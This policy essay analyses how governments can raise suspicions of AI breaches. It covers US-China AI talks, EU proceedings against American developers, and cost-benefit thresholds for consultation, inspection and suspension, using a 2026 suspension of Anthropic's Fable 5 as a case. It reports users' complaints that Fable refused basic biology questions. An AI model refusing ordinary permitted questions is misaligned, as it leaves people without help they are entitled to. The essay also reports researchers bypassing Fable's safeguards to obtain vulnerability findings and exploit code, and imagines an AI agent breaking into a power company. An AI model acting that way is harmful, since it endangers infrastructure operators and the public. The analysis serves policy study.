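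Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its controls on technology. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, and the United States had not yet published its own when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. When an understanding is unwritten, neither side has a text to cite if it later suspects the other of a breach.

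The leaders' meeting was separate from the next round of the AI dialogue, which the two sides had set for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December, neither government appeared to have publicly confirmed that this round took place. There was also no public sign that they had agreed on the threshold for an alert or that the channel was working.

### European proceedings and the American reaction

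Enforcement can also cause a dispute between allies. Bloomberg reported in December that the European Commission's plan to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could escalate tensions with the United States. American dominance in AI is central to Trump's policy, so he may treat a case against two leading American developers as an attack on that policy, whatever the evidence about the hacks.

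This remains a prediction. In a dispute like this, the likely danger is economic retaliation, and fear of it can do harm before anyone retaliates. If the Commission drops a well-founded case to avoid tariffs, companies will learn that political support protects them. If it has already announced the case, dropping it will also look like surrender, and the Commission will itself lose public support for backing down.

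Two facts could make the Commission's security questions look less hostile. It sent them to Chinese companies as well as American ones, and the US Federal Trade Commission has been investigating the same two American developers. The US government would find it hard to argue that merely asking them about safety is an attack on the United States. A large fine would be harder to defend on these grounds, especially if no Chinese company received one.

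According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the hacks as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the AI Act exempts research activities. American officials might see this legal theory as stretching the law to reach American laboratories. The Commission could weaken that objection by publishing its interpretation before it opens a case, so that the rule doesn't seem written for two defendants.

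### Why silence can also escalate

Saying nothing until the evidence is strong has dangers too, because a government still acts on a suspicion it keeps to itself. Suppose American analysts think that a hidden Chinese data centre holds between 20,000 and 200,000 advanced chips. If Washington can't ask, cautious planners will prepare for the higher number by building faster or tightening export controls. China will see these preparations without knowing the reason, and may make its own. American officials drew a similar worst-case conclusion about Iraq when they could not see inside its protected sites.

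Silence is also dangerous when the other side has already noticed an event. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, Chinese investigators may trace the break-in to American servers within hours. They would then have to judge whether it was an attack without hearing from the American government, which might be able to explain it.

The argument is weaker when the suspicion is private and the suspected breach would develop slowly. If a government suspects that a rival may exceed a limit on chips in two years' time, waiting a month for a better satellite image does little harm, and the rival has nothing to explain in the meantime. Asking reduces fear only if the answer is believable. If Russia had told Ukraine in February 2022 that its troops were on an exercise, Ukraine would have had little reason to relax unless the troops then went home.

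The choice between asking and waiting depends on how fast the danger is growing, whether the other side has already seen something alarming, and whether it could give an answer others can check.

### Making a query look routine

A fixed procedure reduces alarm because the accuser no longer chooses when to ask. If each side must answer the same ten questions about its large data centres every quarter, neither can infer anything about an attack from their arrival. American and Chinese military officials already meet in this way. One working group, on crisis communication, met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and another, on avoiding unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The second meeting went ahead even though it overlapped with the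 Shenzhen summit and the dispute over chips.

Routine questions have to be general, however, and an urgent suspicion about one building may need an answer before the next quarter. A procedure for urgent questions, such as the Vienna Document's, still shows who is under suspicion, and its fixed deadline can make a late answer look like guilt. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this by setting a short deadline for acknowledging a concern and a longer one for clarifying it. A state that needs longer could send a partial answer and a date for the rest.

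Technical contacts can settle narrow factual questions before politicians take a position. An engineer could ask whether an IP address used to attack a hospital at a particular time belonged to a company's test environment, and the other side could check its logs. In the same Straits Times report on the alert system, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says such a mechanism doesn't require the two sides to trust each other first. He recommends named contact points, classes of incident and emergency procedures.

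The contacts need access to the facts and permission to answer. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. If nobody in Beijing had permission to take the call, more engineers wouldn't have helped. Funding is also limited. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main US federal agency for testing AI at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.

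Technical conversations can look like spying as well. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former American officials argue that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials who read it a good reason to say less. A short list of permitted questions would help, because engineers on both sides could then refuse to answer any others without seeming to hide a breach.

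Agreed wording does the most to help an accuser back down. Ukraine asked about "unusual" activities, so it didn't have to claim that Russia had broken a rule. An AI channel could likewise use separate forms for a warning about one's own accident, a question about an unexplained event, and an allegation of a breach. A government that had sent only a question could accept an innocent answer without having to withdraw an accusation. In the VOA report, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution similarly distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government asking a question often won't know which it has seen, so the form should let it say so.

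Neutral wording loses its effect if a government uses it only when it is about to impose sanctions, or if a minister publicly accuses the other side of cheating the same day. The most promising way to raise an urgent suspicion is a private, neutrally worded question between technical staff, sent under a procedure that both sides have already used for trivial events. Without that earlier use, a message sent during a crisis would be the first on the channel and wouldn't look routine. The two governments could start by exchanging monthly test messages and reports of minor incidents, long before either has a serious accusation to make.

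## Calculating which response is worth its full cost

Even a private, neutrally worded question can expose a source or alarm a rival. Before sending one, an authority has to compare that harm with the expected benefit, and with the results of doing nothing or responding more harshly. The argument for starting low rests on the same comparison, but with the harm from mild steps set close to zero. The calculations below use invented numbers because nobody has measured the harms and benefits of responding to AI breaches.

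### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the suspected party has committed a breach. Let b be the benefit of a response if there is a breach, meaning the harm it prevents on average compared with doing nothing. Let c be the cost of the response, which arises whether or not there is a breach. Acting is better than doing nothing when:

p × b > c, or p > c/b

Some costs matter only if the party is innocent. A violator may lose customers because of an investigation, but the authority may reasonably decide that it doesn't need to protect a violator's reputation. If the whole cost is of this kind, it arises with probability 1 − p, and the condition becomes:

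p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c/(b + c)

Suppose an inspection has a benefit of 60 if there was a breach and a cost of 25. If the cost always arises, the inspection is worthwhile when the probability of a breach is above 25/60, or about 42%. If the cost only counts when the party is innocent, the threshold is 25/85, or about 29%. Most responses have costs of both kinds. If an inspection leaks medical records from a training dataset, it hurts the patients even if the developer broke a rule, whereas stigma is mainly a concern when the developer is innocent. If 10 of the 25 always arises and 15 only counts when the party is innocent, the threshold is 25/(60 + 15), or about 33%.

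Doing nothing can also be costly. If silence would lead a rival to prepare for the worst and a question would prevent this, the authority should subtract the cost of silence from the cost of asking. Suppose a consultation has a benefit of 20 and a cost of 3, so its threshold is 3/20, or 15%. If silence would cost 2 whether or not there was a breach, the threshold falls to 1/20, or 5%. If silence costs more than asking, the authority should ask even when a breach is very unlikely.

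### Three responses compared

A response can be better than doing nothing but worse than another response. The point at which the harsher of two responses becomes the better one is the difference in their costs divided by the difference in their benefits.

In an invented case, the authority can choose a consultation, an inspection or a suspension, with benefits of 20, 60 and 100 if there is a breach. Their visible costs are 1, 10 and 30. Consultation is worthwhile once the probability of a breach reaches 1/20, or 5%. Inspection becomes better than consultation at (10 − 1)/(60 − 20), or 22.5%, and suspension becomes better than inspection at (30 − 10)/(100 − 60), or 50%. Supporters of low-level responses have this pattern in mind, in which stronger responses require a higher probability of a breach.

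Now suppose that counting hidden costs raises the cost of consultation to 3 and the cost of inspection to 25. Consultation is then worthwhile only from a probability of 15%. Inspection beats consultation only from 55%, but suspension beats consultation from about 34%, so inspection is never the best choice. If hidden costs also raise the cost of suspension to 60, inspection is again the best choice between 55% and 87.5%.

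| Costs of consultation, inspection and suspension | Do nothing | Consult | Inspect | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10 and 30 | Below 5% | 5% to 22.5% | 22.5% to 50% | Above 50% |
| 3, 25 and 30 | Below 15% | 15% to 34% | Never | Above 34% |
| 3, 25 and 60 | Below 15% | 15% to 55% | 55% to 87.5% | Above 87.5% |

An authority has to count hidden costs for every response it considers. If it counts them only for mild steps, it will suspend companies at a 34% probability of a breach when it would otherwise have only consulted them. Criticism of inspections can make a harsher measure look better because nobody has examined that measure as closely.

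Counting the hidden costs also means the authority should be more confident of guilt before it acts at all. In the earlier stigma example, a company flagged by an alarm was 14% likely to be guilty. The authority should consult that company if it counts only the visible costs, but waiting is slightly better once it includes the hidden ones.

In this example, a small change in the estimates can determine whether inspection is ever the best response. If consultation costs 3 and inspection costs 25, inspection is best at some probability only if suspension costs more than 47. An authority is unlikely to know whether the true figure is 45 or 50, but the calculation still shows that the cost of suspension is the estimate that matters most here.

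### What an 18-day suspension left behind

In June 2026 the US government cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for about 18 days. Anthropic had released both AI models, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable has strong safeguards and went on general release. Anthropic gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

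On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of the bypass, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

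The order did not enforce an agreed red line. It is still a useful comparison, because the government took a severe step on early evidence whose importance was in dispute. It allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. The measure was reversible, but several of its effects remained:

- *A stricter filter.* Anthropic trained new software to block the reported technique, which Anthropic says it does in over 99% of cases. The software also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.
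- *New obligations.* Steptoe, a law firm, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to some new models, along with staff and computing power.
- *Compliance work.* Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish the nationality of AI users.
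- *Doubts among customers.* Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, argued that the damage could not be undone, because potential customers had realised that it might be unwise to rely on American models for anything essential.

Some of these effects are partly benefits. Earlier access may help the government find a dangerous flaw before release, but it also lets more people handle an unreleased model. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, users complained after Fable's return that it refused basic biology questions. Those complaints are weak evidence about the suspension, since Fable had blocked some biology questions from the start.

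The loss of trust is the hardest effect to measure. Birchall (2026) reported in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* that Marc Warner, chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, said almost nobody had taken the idea of an American cut-off seriously before that weekend. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. Kahn found that more American companies were talking about open-source models, which they can run themselves. But the most capable ones come from China and carry their own risks.

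Switching to alternatives is much harder than talking about them. Birchall found few credible European substitutes and cited a survey in which 43% of organisations put cost and performance ahead of keeping AI work in their home market. Forrester's *Total Recall* adds that most businesses had not yet meaningfully built Fable into their systems because it had just come out. The same order a year later would probably have done much more damage.

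Some of the customers' new caution is also justified, as are some of the falls in share prices after an investigation. The US government already had the power to cut off access before June, so a customer that now pays for a backup supplier may be correcting an earlier mistake. But the order also gave customers a reason to think the government would use this power again, and the caution this caused is a cost of the order.

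Ending a suspension early reduces only the costs that grow with time. In the invented example, the visible cost of 30 might come from 20 days of suspension at 1.5 a day, with another 30 in lasting damage however long the suspension lasts. If the authority lifts the suspension after 10 days, the total falls by only a quarter, from 60 to 45.

### Information for the next decision

The calculation so far assumes that each response is final, but an authority often takes a mild step to find out whether it needs a harsher one. What it learns has value even if the step itself prevents no harm.

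Suppose that the probability of a breach is 30% and that the full costs are 3, 25 and 60. The best single response is consultation, which is worth 20 × 0.3 − 3 = 3. Now suppose that a test could tell the authority for certain whether there was a breach. If there was, the authority would suspend, for a gain of 100 − 60 = 40. If there wasn't, it would do nothing. Before the result is known, this plan is worth 0.3 × 40 = 12, which is 9 more than consultation, so the authority should accept a cost of up to 9 for the test.

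If the test finds only 70% of breaches but never reports one that didn't happen, the plan is worth 0.3 × 0.7 × 40 = 8.4, and the test is worth up to 5.4. An inspection that costs 25 would not be worth it, but a narrower check might cost less than 5.4.

In this example, even a perfect test is worth at most 14. It reaches that value at 55%, where the authority has the most trouble choosing between consultation and inspection. At 5% the test is worth only 2, because the authority would probably do nothing anyway, and at 95% it is worth 3, because the authority would probably suspend.

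Information can change the estimate of the benefit as well as the probability. The dispute in June was about how much harm the government could prevent by disabling Fable, as nobody disputed that the Amazon researchers had got around a safeguard. Anthropic said on the day of the order that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same ability. It later found that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others with access to the Amazon report could repeat the test.

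If attackers could do the same thing with another model, disabling Fable would have prevented little harm. If this reduced the benefit of suspension from 100 to 40, and the cost was 60, suspension would be a mistake even if the bypass were certain. The government could have tested this by giving the same task to a few other models before it sent the order. That would probably have taken hours, disclosed nothing new to the public and interrupted nobody's work.

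A mild step can also destroy information. If a question prompts a guilty company to empty a warehouse, later inspections become less likely to find anything. The authority should subtract that loss from the value of the answer, and asking may then be worse than doing nothing.

### Repeated false alarms

A small error in one case becomes a large one when an authority repeats it. Suppose an authority has 100 suspicions a year, each with a 10% chance of being true, and responds to every one with a consultation. On average, 10 of the suspected breaches are real, and consulting on those brings a total benefit of 200. If each consultation costs 1, the policy gains 100 a year, but if hidden costs raise the cost of each to 3, the policy loses 100. The average loss is only 1 per case, so officials who look at one case at a time could easily miss it.

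The cost may also change with repetition. A customer that tolerates one inquiry into its supplier may leave after the third. If this raises the cost of another consultation from 3 to 5, the threshold rises from 15% to 25%. Repetition could also lower the cost, because a company that has answered the same questions before has the documents ready, and outsiders may stop paying attention.

A method's past false alarms are evidence about its next alarm. If a method of reading power data has raised 20 alarms and only one was true, the authority should put the chance that the next one is true at roughly 5%, unless it has other evidence. When the full costs are counted, that chance is too low to justify even a consultation.

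However, ignoring such alarms completely would be risky, because a violator that learned of the policy could arrange its work so that only the power readings revealed the violation. The authority can instead respond to a small random share of these alarms, or wait until a second kind of evidence points to the same site.

### Costs that fall on third parties

The cost in the formula should include harm to everyone the response affects, and many of the people affected in June had no part in the dispute. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter from cybersecurity experts who objected that the order took the best tools away from defenders, according to Fortune (2026). The head of one security company, quoted by SC Media, argued that attackers would keep using powerful models while defenders obeyed the rules.

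European users lost access too. A European Commission spokesman said such emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The EU then had to negotiate access with the White House rather than with Anthropic, according to The Next Web (2026). An authority that answers only to its own citizens may leave costs like these out of its calculation.

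In the invented example, suppose that suspension costs third parties 25 on top of the 60. Even if the breach is certain, suspension is then worth 100 − 85 = 15, whereas inspection is worth 35, so the authority should never suspend. The formula c/(b + c) would set the threshold for suspension too low for this extra cost, because a hospital that loses a security tool suffers just as much if the developer is guilty.

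An authority that counts third parties' losses from a response also has to count the harm they avoid when the response prevents an attack. In June the argument for suspension would have been much stronger if Fable had given attackers a new ability to break into hospitals.

A narrower measure can reduce these costs. The government's late-June letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, allowed named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to have access to Mythos without a licence. If the government had made these exceptions from the start, some defenders could have kept working during the dispute, though ordinary customers abroad would still have lost access.

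### Accusers who pay nothing

Even if the formula counts every cost, the deciding party's own costs and benefits may differ from the total. If an accuser bears only 3 of an inspection's total cost of 25 but receives the whole benefit of 60, it gains from an inspection whenever the probability of a breach is above 5%, although the threshold for everyone together is about 42%. The accuser also has a reason to exaggerate its evidence, so the authority should make its own estimate of the probability.

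An accuser that wants the suspect's secrets may treat a leak as a benefit. If the secrets are worth more to it than its share of the inspection's cost, it will want an inspection even when it knows that the suspect has complied, so better evidence of innocence won't make it withdraw the request.

In June, the government that issued the order bore little of the cost, most of which fell on Anthropic and its customers. The government therefore had less reason than they did to look for a narrower measure, though this doesn't show that it acted in bad faith.

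Charging accusers the full cost would create the opposite problem by deterring worthwhile inspections. If 100 states share the benefit of an inspection equally, each receives only 0.6, and none would pay 25 to request one, even if it were sure of the breach. This is another reason to charge accusers only for bad faith. A body that considers the costs and benefits to all members can then decide whether to inspect.

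### Losses that nobody can undo

The formula treats a cost of 25 the same whether or not someone can later undo it. The difference matters when better evidence is coming. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this problem for decisions about land. Society can still build on a wilderness if it later learns that it should have, but it can't restore one it has built on if it later learns that the wilderness was precious. Leaving the land alone has extra value because society can still act on what it learns. Economists call this quasi-option value, and it exists even for someone who isn't averse to risk.

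The same reasoning applies to an inspection that might leak a secret. Suppose the probability of a breach is 60%, the full costs are again 3, 25 and 60, and the authority can use only one response. Inspecting now is worth 60 × 0.6 − 25 = 11. If the authority waits a month, new evidence will show whether there was a breach, but the delay will reduce the benefit of every response by 10%.

If the authority did not account for the new evidence, its best response in a month would be a consultation worth 18 × 0.6 − 3 = 7.8, so it would inspect now. With the new evidence, it can suspend a violator, for a gain of 90 − 60 = 30, and leave an innocent company alone. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The quasi-option value of waiting is the difference, 18 − 7.8 = 10.2.

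If the authority could undo all the harm of a mistaken inspection once the company was cleared, inspecting now would be worth 0.6 × (60 − 25) = 21, and the authority wouldn't need to wait. The case for waiting therefore depends on irreversible effects, such as the leak of a training method.

A breach can be irreversible too, which gives the authority a reason to act early. If the suspect might copy a dangerous model to other countries within the month, the new evidence may arrive too late to help. In this example, waiting is better only if the delay reduces the benefit by less than about 28%. The authority therefore has to estimate how quickly its chance to prevent harm is disappearing, as well as how likely the breach is.

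The authority can sometimes keep both options open by privately ordering the company to preserve its logs and record a cryptographic hash of the model's weights. The company keeps its secrets, and the authority can still check later what happened. However, a guilty company learns from the order that it is being watched, and the order doesn't stop anyone from copying the model.
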